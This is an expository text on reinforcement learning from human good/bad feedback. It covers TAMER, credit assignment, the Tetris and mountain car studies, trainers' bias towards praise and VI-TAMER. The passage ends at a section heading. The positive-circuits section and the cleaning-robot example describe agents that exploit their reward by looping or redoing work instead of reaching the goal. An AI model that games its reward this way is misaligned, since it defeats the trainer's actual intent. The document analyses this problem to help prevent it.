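# Learning sequential tasks from human evaluative feedback in reinforcement learning

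## Evaluative feedback and what makes a task sequential

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. In learning from human evaluative feedback, a person called the trainer replaces this rule by watching the agent act and signalling "good" or "bad", by pressing a button or speaking a word. The agent must learn the whole task from these signals. The feedback is evaluative because it rates the agent's behaviour without showing what the agent should have done instead.

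Knox and Stone (2009) stated the problem formally in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and chooses an action. The trainer, who understands some agreed measure of performance, occasionally sends a positive or negative number that correlates with their opinion of the agent's recent actions. From these numbers alone, the agent must learn to score as well as possible on the measure, which it cannot see. According to *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a shorter restatement, the measure lets researchers compare learning methods, though in ordinary use the trainer could have any goal.

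For example, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, placed a simulated robot on a 5×5 grid with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. At each step the robot moves up, right, down or left, or stays put, and then waits until the trainer clicks "NICE MOVE" or "BAD MOVE". Wang and colleagues told trainers to click the first button if the latest action was consistent with the task and the second if it was not. One task is to go directly to the table, and another is to patrol back and forth between the table and the fridge.

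Because the robot waits, it is clear which action a click refers to. Faster tasks require credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions a piece of feedback is about. Knox and Stone judged that a trainer can label single actions when several seconds pass between steps, but not when the agent takes several steps per second.

### Return, value and advantage

Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. On the grid, the states are the 25 cells and the actions are the four moves and staying put. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so two robots in the same cell face the same prospects, however they got there. Knox and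 Stone write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function, where only the trainer determines what counts as good behaviour.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. To illustrate the remaining terms with numbers, suppose a programmer does supply a reward of 1 for the move that reaches the table and 0 for every other move, and the run ends at the table. Let γ be 0.9, assume every move succeeds, and ignore the other objects.

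The return is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A robot that starts three moves from the table and walks straight there collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. From four moves away, the return would be 0.729. Discounting makes the short route better than the long one here, since the undiscounted total is 1 for both.

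The state value V is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Here E denotes the average over whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment. Under the policy of walking straight to the table, V is 0.81 at three moves' distance, 0.9 at two and 1 at one. The action value Q is the expected return if the agent first takes some particular action, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy from then on:

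Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Three moves from the table, stepping towards it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, staying put is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and stepping away is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656.

The advantage of an action is the difference between these two quantities:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If a robot one move from the table steps onto it half the time and stays put the other half, its V there is about 0.909. Stepping onto the table has a Q of 1, so its advantage is about +0.09, while staying put has an advantage of about −0.09. Once the robot has learned to step onto the table every time, V rises to 1, and the same step has an advantage of 0 even though its Q is still 1.

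With γ at 0, the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward. When the robot is three moves from the table, every action has a value of 0, so the values don't help it choose. One action has a higher value than the others only when the robot is in a cell next to the table. A myopic agent is therefore a poor choice for this programmed reward. It may still suit human feedback, because a trainer can click "NICE MOVE" before the robot reaches the table.

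### Other ways to tell an agent what to do

Good/bad feedback is one of several ways a person can teach an agent. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, divide human input into demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, and advice, in which the person does not. They divide advice into guidance about future actions and feedback on past ones. Feedback can be purely evaluative, or it can also correct the action. The table compares evaluative feedback with its main alternatives.

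| Input | What the person supplies | For "go to the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | A scoring rule, written in advance | 1 on arrival, 0 otherwise |
| Demonstration | The behaviour itself | Steering the robot to the table |
| Correction | A verdict and the action that would have been right | "Bad, go left" |
| Pairwise preference | A choice between two stretches of behaviour | "The second walk was better" |
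| Evaluative feedback | A verdict on what the agent has just done | "Bad move" |

A programmed reward takes no further effort from the person once it exists, but writing one that captures the intention is hard. Poole and Lee give the example of a cleaning robot that dirties the room again to collect more reward for cleaning it. Rewards that arrive only at the end of a task also make learning slow, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central obstacles. A common remedy is to add a second, more frequent signal to the task's own reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call this "shaping", which can be confusing because Knox and Stone took the word from animal training, where it means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Their trainer's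 signal replaces the programmed reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a signal from replacing the reward, which matters because the original objective remains the standard of success when a signal is added, but only the trainer can judge success when the reward is replaced.

Demonstrations carry far more information than a click, but somebody has to be able to give them. Knox and Stone note that this is difficult for robots with more moving parts than a simple control panel can handle, and for simulated helicopter flight, where the demonstrator would first have to become an expert. Judging a task is often easier than performing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve athletes without being able to match them. Corrections fall between demonstrations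 and evaluative feedback. They require the person to know the right action, and Knox and Stone point out that a trainer may know that the agent did badly without knowing exactly why.

On the grid, "Bad move" rules out one of five actions, while "Bad, go left" rules out all but one. "Nice move" also leaves some uncertainty, because most cells have more than one shortest route to the table and the trainer is approving only one step of one route.

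Pairwise preferences take less of the person's time. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues that showed people two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. It fitted a reward function to the answers by assuming that the chance of preferring a clip is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the clips had totals of 3 and 2, the chance of preferring the first would be e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73 per cent. Comparisons on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions could be enough. But a comparison does not show which step made the difference, so the learner must spread each judgement over the whole clip.

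Zhang and colleagues sort methods for learning from evaluative feedback by how they interpret a click on "NICE MOVE". Some treat the click as reward, an instant rating that the agent should add up over time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that converted the trainer's signals into rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and counted silence as 0. It learned useful behaviour from consistent trainers and worse behaviour from inconsistent ones. Other methods treat the click as something closer to Q or the advantage, a judgement that already accounts for where the action leads. An agent counts the future twice if it adds up such judgements, and ignores the future if it treats instant ratings as long-run judgements.

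### What it means for a task to extend over time

Researchers describe tasks as sequential or temporally extended for at least three reasons. An action's worth may become clear only later, the right action may depend on what happened earlier, or the task may consist of smaller tasks. These properties often occur together, but each requires something different from the trainer and the learner.

"Go to the table" is sequential mainly because its actions have delayed consequences. Suppose the trainer also wants the robot to avoid the chair, which stands directly between the robot and the table. The robot has to sidestep, which first takes it one cell farther from its goal. An agent learning from the programmed reward would have to learn that the sidestep is worthwhile by propagating the reward of 1 for arrival back through the intervening steps. A trainer who can see the grid can approve the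 sidestep at once. Knox and Stone build on this, arguing that an attentive trainer weighs the long-term effects of an action before giving feedback on it. On their account, the feedback is therefore a direct label on recent behaviour, and the agent can choose the action it expects the trainer to approve of most without planning ahead.

The argument is convincing on a grid of 25 cells. But in Knox and Stone's scheme, the agent can have a short horizon only because the trainer foresees the long-term consequences, which gets harder as tasks grow. Knox and Stone partly acknowledge this. They write that if there are actions the trainer does not know about or cannot value, the agent needs some way of exploring beyond the action with the highest predicted approval.

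Still, the feedback in "go to the table" depends only on the robot's cell and its move. In patrolling, it also depends on where the robot has come from. If the table is at the left end of a row and the fridge is at the right end, moving right from the middle cell is correct when the robot has just come from the table and wrong when it has just come from the fridge. If the robot tries that move ten times on each leg, an error-free trainer will click "NICE MOVE" ten times and "BAD MOVE" ten times. A learner that averages its feedback for each cell and action will get zero for moving right, and likewise for moving left, even with more feedback or a more careful trainer.

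The shape of the route can hide the problem. A robot that goes out along one row and returns along another can patrol by a fixed rule for each cell, because each cell is used on only one leg. But feedback on the same move still conflicts between legs if the trainer judges it by whether it brings the robot nearer to its current target.

This is history dependence, and the usual reward function of an MDP cannot express it, because that function takes in only the current state and action. Wang and colleagues point out that with n states and m actions, such reward functions can express at most mⁿ distinct behaviours. For the grid that is 5²⁵, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁷, whereas there is no limit to the number of tasks that one can describe as sequences of events. They also note that there are infinitely many reward functions, and that one could argue each defines a different task, since any two will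 lead to different behaviour in some environment. The comparison therefore holds for a fixed grid and does not settle which formalism is more expressive in general.

The standard fix is to enlarge the state until it is Markov again. For the patrol, one extra bit is enough, to record whether the robot last visited the table or the fridge. The 25 states become 50, and the contradiction disappears because "middle cell, coming from the table" and "middle cell, coming from the fridge" are separate entries. But whoever adds that bit must already know that the task is a patrol, which is what the trainer is trying to teach. A designer who does not know the task in advance has to record more. When Wang and colleagues tested two older methods, TAMER and COACH, alongside their own, they added to the robot's position the order in which it had visited the objects, for example charger first and table second.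 A full record of this kind grows with every lap of a patrol, and a learner that treats each new record as a new state reaches states for which it has no feedback yet.

History dependence also makes the trainer's work harder. To press the right button, the trainer has to remember which leg the robot is on and assume that the robot can tell the two legs apart. The trainer cannot confirm this from the screen, because a robot without the extra bit can make the same wrong move as one that has the bit but has not finished learning.

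The third property is composition. Wang and colleagues take dog training as their model. One website gives instructions for 52 tricks, and a dog has to learn eight of the others before it can learn to fetch a drink from the fridge. A single reward at the end could not teach all of that. In the same way, a trainer can teach the robot to reach the table, then to reach the fridge, then to do one after the other, and finally to keep repeating the sequence. The trainer now has to find a suitable set of lessons and put them in order, which is a different skill from judging a move. The learner has to retain earlier lessons and combine them using connectives such as "and", "then", "until" or "again and again". Wang and colleagues supply these connectives through temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Zhang and colleagues survey another arrangement, in which a person names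 the next subgoal and a lower-level agent chooses the individual moves. The learner then doesn't have to find the subgoals itself, but a person who knows them has to be available to name them during training.

A task can have some of the three properties and lack others. "Stay clear of the chair and stay clear of the table" is a composite task, but the current cell and the move are enough to judge each step. If the robot has to alternate between moving and staying put, each action can be judged without waiting for later consequences, but only by someone who knows the previous action. A method that handles delayed consequences well may therefore fail on a patrol, and its success at "go to the table" is not evidence that it can learn to patrol.

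Delayed consequences require foresight, and history dependence requires memory. The trainer can supply foresight by approving a sidestep whose benefit comes later, or the learner can supply it by planning with a discount factor well above 0. Memory is harder for the trainer to supply with a click. The trainer may know which leg of the patrol the robot is on, but "NICE MOVE" does not convey that information, so it has to be in the learner's state or in the way the task is written down. This leaves the question of how much foresight and memory should come from the trainer, the learner, and the representation of the task.

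## TAMER: learning to predict approval and acting on it at once

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, relies on the trainer to do nearly all of the thinking about an action's long-term consequences. The agent learns to predict how strongly the trainer would approve of each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method in *TAMER* for tasks slow enough for a trainer to judge every action separately, and extended it to faster tasks a year later.

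Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, trace TAMER's design to two beliefs about trainers. The first, which also underlies Knox and Stone's argument about the sidestep, is that trainers already weigh long-term effects. The second is that feedback is delayed only by the time the trainer takes to form a judgement and press the button. TAMER has three modules. Credit assignment turns each press into labels for recent actions, supervised learning fits a model of the trainer's feedback to these labelled examples, and action selection uses the model's predictions to choose an action.

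### Spreading a press over recent actions

Credit assignment is easy in a slow task. Knox and Stone's Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, and trainers judged each placement while the next piece was falling. In faster tasks, TAMER divides the credit for each feedback signal among several steps.

The division depends on an assumed probability density f over the trainer's reaction time. Knox and Stone set the density to zero below 0.2 seconds, since people cannot respond faster than that. They spread it evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for one simulated task, and the later robot study used 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the step's share of the credit is the area under the density between those times:

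cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, assuming each press responds to a single step. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a simulated car takes a step every 0.15 seconds, and the density is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The car has been accelerating left and switches to accelerating right. The trainer approves and, 0.45 seconds after the switch, presses the positive key, which is worth +1. Each step's share is its overlap with the window from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the key press, divided by the window's length of 0.6 seconds.

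| Step, in seconds before the press | Action | Overlap with the window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.15 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 | Right | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.30–0.45 | Right | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.45–0.60 | Left | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.60–0.75 | Left | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.75–0.90 | Left | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Accelerating right gets 0.42 of the credit and accelerating left gets 0.58, so most of the praise goes to the action the trainer was glad to see end. If the trainer presses again two steps later, while the car is still accelerating right, the switch is 0.75 seconds in the past and accelerating right gets 0.92 of the credit for the second press. A single press soon after a change of action is therefore weak evidence of which action the trainer approved, and the method relies on the errors averaging out over many presses.

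### Fitting the model and choosing an action

The second module learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback that the trainer would give for action a in state s. TAMER does not prescribe a type of model. In the 2009 version for fast tasks, the model is linear, which means that it describes each state and action by a list of numerical features and multiplies each feature by a weight. The agent scales the features of each recent step by the step's share of the credit and adds them into a single blended list x. It then compares the model's prediction for x with the actual feedback h and moves the weights w by a small step size α:

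error = h − w·x
w ← w + α × error × x

In a simplified version of this example, the model has two weights, one for each direction, both starting at 0, and α is 0.1. After the first press, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the weight for left becomes 0.058 and the weight for right becomes 0.042. For the second press, the prediction is 0.058 × 0.083 + 0.042 × 0.917 ≈ 0.043, so the error is about 0.957. The update raises the weight for right to about 0.13 and the weight for left to about 0.07, so the model now ranks the actions as the trainer intended. Knox and Stone's model had many more weights, because the right direction depends on the car's position and speed.

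Later versions label every step separately. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) describe each press as adding its share to the label of each recent step. Several quick presses produce a larger label, so a trainer with only two keys can still show how strongly they approve or disapprove.

The versions also differ in how they handle missing feedback. The 2009 agent skipped the update when there was none, because the trainer might have looked away or been satisfied with the result and stopped giving feedback. In later experiments on a grid, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step and counted a step without feedback as 0.

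Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so the same action would earn less praise later. They had not tested this, but they chose learning rules that make small, continual updates and therefore give recent feedback more influence. The agent will behave correctly as long as the model ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if its predictions don't match the trainer's numbers.

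Action selection is then a single comparison:

a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

The agent therefore takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. Most reinforcement-learning agents also take some random actions, because otherwise they might never discover better ones. Knox and Stone found that their TAMER agents usually didn't need random actions, because the trainer's criticism has the same effect. Suppose a robot's model predicts 0.8 for moving right from some cell and 0.2 for moving up, and α is again a fixed step size, this time 0.2. A "BAD MOVE" worth −1 lowers the prediction for moving right to 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.44. Another lowers it to about 0.15, which is below the 0.2 for moving up, so the robot now moves up instead.

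### Reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero

In 2008, Knox and Stone wrote that TAMER should not count as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their later papers describe it as reinforcement learning with γ = 0. The two descriptions fit the same procedure, as the definition of the action value shows. If the model's predictions serve as the reward and γ is 0, only the predicted feedback for the current action remains:

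Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a)

The reward model and the action-value function are now the same, so the agent needs no further computation once it has the model.

The effect on learning is clearest in an ordinary algorithm such as Sarsa, which estimates action values from experience. After taking action a in state s, a Sarsa agent receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and chooses its next action a′. It then updates its estimate:

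Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target for the update, r + γQ(s′, a′), includes another of the agent's own estimates. Early in training that estimate is usually wrong, and it keeps changing as the agent's behaviour changes. Setting γ to 0 and replacing the programmed reward r with the trainer's feedback h gives:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[h − Q(s, a)]

The target is now a number from outside the agent, so learning has become regression, the branch of supervised learning that fits a function to examples with numerical labels. Knox and Stone published instructions for this conversion. In addition to the changes to γ and the reward, they tell programmers to remove random exploration, skip updates when there is no feedback, switch off Sarsa's mechanism for passing credit back to earlier steps, and consider a smaller step size.

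Supervised learning is simpler than reinforcement learning and has better-developed tools, such as those for choosing between models. Treating the task as supervised learning is legitimate only if the labels already account for each action's later consequences. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with chess. A typical programmed reward is 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A player watching the game can criticise a blunder as soon as it happens, long before it leads to a loss. This criticism carries much more information per move than the programmed reward, which cannot be wrong because it defines success, but people make mistakes, get bored and accept mediocre play.

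What TAMER learns therefore depends on how the trainer uses the buttons. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to go to a table and clicks "NICE MOVE" only when it arrives. Only the last move gets a label. With γ at 0, the approval doesn't spread to earlier moves, so the robot learns no more about the earlier cells than a myopic agent would from a programmed reward for arrival. The same number of clicks spread along the route would teach it much more. Credit assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the trainer's reaction time, which is under a second, while the consequences of an early move may be many steps away.

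### Training Tetris players

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid, completed rows disappear, and the game ends when the blocks pile up past the top. The game suits a trainer with foresight because a person can see at once that leaving a hole under other blocks is a bad idea, even though it may do no harm for some time.

Knox and Stone's agent chose the final position of each piece from a list and described each placement by how it would change 22 board features, such as column heights and the number of holes. The features matter because a 10×20 board has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations. By learning weights for them, the agent could apply criticism for creating one hole to boards the trainer had never seen.

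Nine people took part, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. None of them learned anything about the agent's features or algorithm. Each trained two agents for practice and then a third, whose results Knox and Stone reported. Knox and Stone estimated in their instructions that practice would take 5 or 10 minutes and the real session about 15. They also suggested that if the agent was not doing something the trainer wanted, the trainer could criticise more and praise less until it did, then praise it heavily. For trainers who followed this advice, the amount of praise depended on how the agent had been playing as well as on the merits of each placement.

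By their third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's score alone.

| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games needed for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
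| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games but finished far behind, with the genetic algorithm reaching a peak nearly 9,000 times higher. The genetic algorithm and cross-entropy search try out whole sets of weights, play many games with each, and keep the sets that score best, rather than estimating the value of each move.

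Knox and Stone qualify this early lead by noting that another version of the relational agent had reached about 42 lines in its third game. Its designers rejected that version because it had lost this skill by the fifth game and never recovered. Such unlearning was common among Tetris agents that estimated values, and Knox and Stone described theirs as the only such agent that clearly avoided it. That claim rests mainly on training by one of them, because the nine participants usually stopped once the agent played satisfactorily.

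Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they had decided they could not train the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learner was limiting performance. Some high-scoring agents used the same kind of linear function, so the features could support much better play. But a linear function that is good enough to choose moves may still be too simple to reproduce a person's feedback, and the constant step size may also have limited the agent. The study could not rule out that the trainers' judgement was a limit too, since someone who can recognise a bad placement may not be able to rank two good ones well enough to clear half a million lines in a game.

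### Training a car to climb a hill

The second study used mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of one side. It cannot drive straight up, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The right action therefore often takes it away from its goal. About every 150 milliseconds, the agent chose to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Knox and Stone spread each press over recent steps, as in the earlier example.

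Nineteen people trained the car, four of them without a background in computer science. Each completed three runs of 20 episodes (an episode is one trip to the top), and Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice. The instructions told participants from the field of artificial intelligence to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, and to notice exactly when to change direction. These trainers had therefore worked out the plan before they gave the agent any feedback, and when they approved of backing away from the goal, they were passing on what they had learned by trial and error.

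For comparison, Knox and Stone ran two Sarsa agents that received −1 for every step until they reached the top. They tuned one for the best total reward over its first 3 episodes and the other for the best over 20. On average, the TAMER agents outperformed the first Sarsa agent throughout and the second for five episodes, after which the second did about as well. Over all 20 episodes, the TAMER agents spent less total time reaching the goal than either Sarsa agent.

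The agents' performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer-science background did as well as the others or marginally better, but four people are too few to show that training is equally easy for everyone.

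Counting episodes leaves out some of the effort on both sides. Knox and Stone adjusted Sarsa's settings through at least 50 rounds of testing before the comparison began, and the trainers had a practice run. The count also omits the trainers' time, which is the main resource TAMER uses and one that Sarsa doesn't need. TAMER's advantage is therefore greatest where each trial is expensive or dangerous, as it is for a physical robot. It matters less in a simulator that can play thousands of games overnight, because the autonomous methods can keep training.

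Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER agents reach a good policy sooner than autonomous agents, but that well-tuned autonomous agents eventually reach a better one. By 2010 they were combining human feedback with programmed reward, hoping to get both benefits.

### What the agent does not learn

TAMER's design makes it flexible as well as quick to train. Knox and colleagues used it to teach a mobile robot called Nexi five ways of moving in response to an object that the trainer could carry. These included approaching the object, stopping about two feet away from it, and turning away from it. Only the feedback changed from one behaviour to the next. Approaching the object took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four behaviours took between 5 and 10 minutes each. Knox trained all of them himself, so these times show what an expert could do after solving some early technical problems.

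In every case, Nexi's learned model predicted which action the trainer would approve of at each distance and angle, but it didn't represent what the trainer was trying to achieve. In Knox and Stone's terms, such a model can encode a policy but not the more general goals of the task, and the trainer has to micromanage. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a TAMER trainer has to teach the agent to go left at a corner in its route, whereas an agent that planned ahead could in principle learn that a certain place is the goal and find the turn itself.

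The model generalises only between situations that its features describe as similar, so the trainer doesn't have to judge every situation but does have to cover every kind of decision the task involves. For "go to the table" on a small grid, this takes a few minutes. On a route through a building, each junction may need its own feedback, even though a single phrase, "go to the kitchen", describes the whole task.

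The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot has learned to reach the table by moving right along a row, and someone then puts a chair in its way. If the robot's state is only its position, its predictions don't change, and it will keep trying to move right into the chair. The trainer has to return and criticise the move until another action has a higher prediction, then teach the robot the rest of the detour. If someone later removes the chair, the robot will still take the detour, because its model never contained the trainer's goal, which has stayed the same throughout.

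An agent with a model of the grid and a simple goal-based reward, such as −1 for every move that does not reach the table and 0 for the one that does, could work out the detour on its own and might even find a shorter route than the trainer knew. TAMER cannot find such a route except by accident, because its only measure of success is predicted approval.

Better features can reduce the retraining. If the state includes the position of the nearest obstacle and the trainer has taught the robot to step around obstacles, the robot may cope with a chair in a new place. But the designer, rather than the trainer, then has to anticipate the change, and the robot still has no goal to plan towards. For a patrol, the designer would also have to add a memory of past visits, because TAMER's model has none.

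Knox and Stone also proposed investigating how TAMER would have to change for tasks in which the trainer could not judge behaviour within a short time, either because some of it was hidden or because its results came later. In such tasks the agent would have to do some of the planning, which requires a discount factor above 0. But a higher discount factor would not be enough by itself. The agent would add up predicted approval over many steps, and this total would lead it to the goal only if the trainer's feedback made reaching the goal worth more than continuing to collect approval along the way.

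## Knox and Stone's experiments on planning ahead for human reward

Between 2012 and 2014, Knox and Stone published six experiments on whether agents that plan ahead for human approval learn what their trainers are trying to teach.

Knox and Stone distinguish the agent's learning objective from the task objective. The learning objective is a number the agent can calculate, such as the total human reward it expects. "Human reward" is their term for the trainer's positive and negative signals. The task objective is what the trainer wants, such as getting to some water quickly. The designer chooses the learning objective, and a bad choice can produce an agent that collects a lot of reward but never reaches the water.

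### How far ahead earlier systems looked

Researchers who program a reward rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone looked at six earlier systems that learned from people's positive and negative signals, and wrote to some of the researchers for unpublished values. Five of the six used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9. A reward ten steps away keeps less than 3 per cent of its value when γ is 0.7 and about 35 per cent when it is 0.9. Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO, had the lowest value. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that they trained it for five months with 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

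The sixth system, the simulated prosthetic arm in Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues' *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, also discounted future reward steeply, although its γ of 0.99 makes it seem an exception. The arm took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second (200 steps) away kept only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent of its value. TAMER was the extreme case, with a γ of 0.

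Nobody had remarked on this pattern before. Knox and Stone suspected that it arose because people reward more than they punish.

### The bias towards positive feedback

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants dragged a bar with the mouse to send a reward signal of any value from −1 to +1. On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's signals were positive. Most participants already favoured positive signals in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, which counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that she was earning more praise as she improved. Some participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on negative signals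 because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

Knox and Stone found a stronger bias in two sets of TAMER data, one from 27 people who trained Tetris agents and one from the 19 mountain car trainers. When they added up each trainer's positive and negative values, the positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment.

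The bias does not harm a TAMER agent. If a trainer is generous by the same amount everywhere, every prediction rises by that amount and the same action still has the highest prediction. But an agent that adds up predictions over many steps can increase its total by making the task last longer.

### Positive circuits

If a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away from it, an agent that steps back and forth between two cells earns an average of 0.5 per step. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop like this, which the agent can repeat indefinitely and which earns more reward than punishment each time round.

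With γ at 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth:

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

Now suppose that the goal is 19 steps away, the trainer gives +1 for each step, and the episode ends when the agent arrives. Going to the goal is then worth:

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁸ = (1 − 0.99¹⁹) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 17.4

The agent gets a higher return by staying in the loop than by reaching the goal, even though the trainer has given twice as much reward per step on the route to the goal. For the route from the start to match the loop's return, the trainer would have to give a reward of about 40 for the last step instead of 1.

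Reinforcement-learning researchers call a task episodic if it ends at certain states and later rewards don't count towards the value of earlier actions. A continuing task has no such break. A designer can turn an episodic task into a continuing one by having the agent treat reaching the goal as a move back to the start. The praised route can then repeat forever, and its value at γ = 0.99 rises to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice the value of the loop.

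| γ | Loop at 0.5 per step | Route to the goal, episode ends | Route to the goal, then restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 | 100 |
| 1 | Infinite | 19 | Infinite |

When the discount factor γ is 1 in an episodic task, endlessly repeating a loop with positive total reward is worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. In a continuing task, the loop and the route to the goal both have infinite value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Researchers therefore generally avoid setting γ to 1 in continuing tasks.

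The table compares values at the start of the route, where looping is worth more than finishing only if γ is above about 0.96. Closer to the goal, looping is worth more at much lower values of γ. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and γ is 0.9. Finishing is worth 1, but repeatedly stepping back and then forwards earns 0, +1, 0, +1 and so on, which is worth about 4.7. An agent could therefore follow the trainer's route almost to the end and then move back and forth just short of the goal.

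Restarting the task also prevents a trainer's general generosity from affecting the agent's choices. In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state, which leaves those choices unchanged. In an episodic task, the same constant adds more to long episodes than to short ones. Even with restarting, the trainer must reward progress toward the goal more than other behavior. If a loop earns as much per step as the route to the goal, the agent has no reason to leave it.

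Knox and Stone considered two other remedies. The first was to make all feedback negative, so that every extra step lowers the agent's total reward. They rejected this because the designer would have to know in advance that every state that ends the task is a goal, and the trainer could no longer mark one as a failure. The second was to credit the agent with some positive reward for the time after an episode ends. Restarting is a version of this in which the credit equals the reward the agent expects from a new start.

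### VI-TAMER

To test these ideas, Knox and Stone needed an agent that was good at maximising the sum of predicted reward. With a poor planner, they could not have told whether a failure to reach the goal came from the objective or the planning. They therefore built VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's credit assignment and its model of the trainer's feedback, Ĥ, but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard planning method.

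Value iteration requires a model of the environment, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The designers supplied this model, so the agent had a correct map of its grid from the beginning. The method repeatedly applies one update to every state:

V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The new value of a state is the predicted feedback for the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action leads to. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest value in the square brackets.

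Repeated updates spread the value of praise backwards along the route. If the trainer has praised only the final move into the goal, the cells on the route get values of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, counting back from the goal, and a robot ten cells away can follow them. With γ at 0, VI-TAMER would behave exactly like TAMER.

In the experiments, the robot took a step about every 800 milliseconds, and VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells of its grid every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per step. The trainer's feedback kept changing Ĥ, but the agent's behaviour usually caught up within a few steps.

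### Planning with old feedback in mountain car

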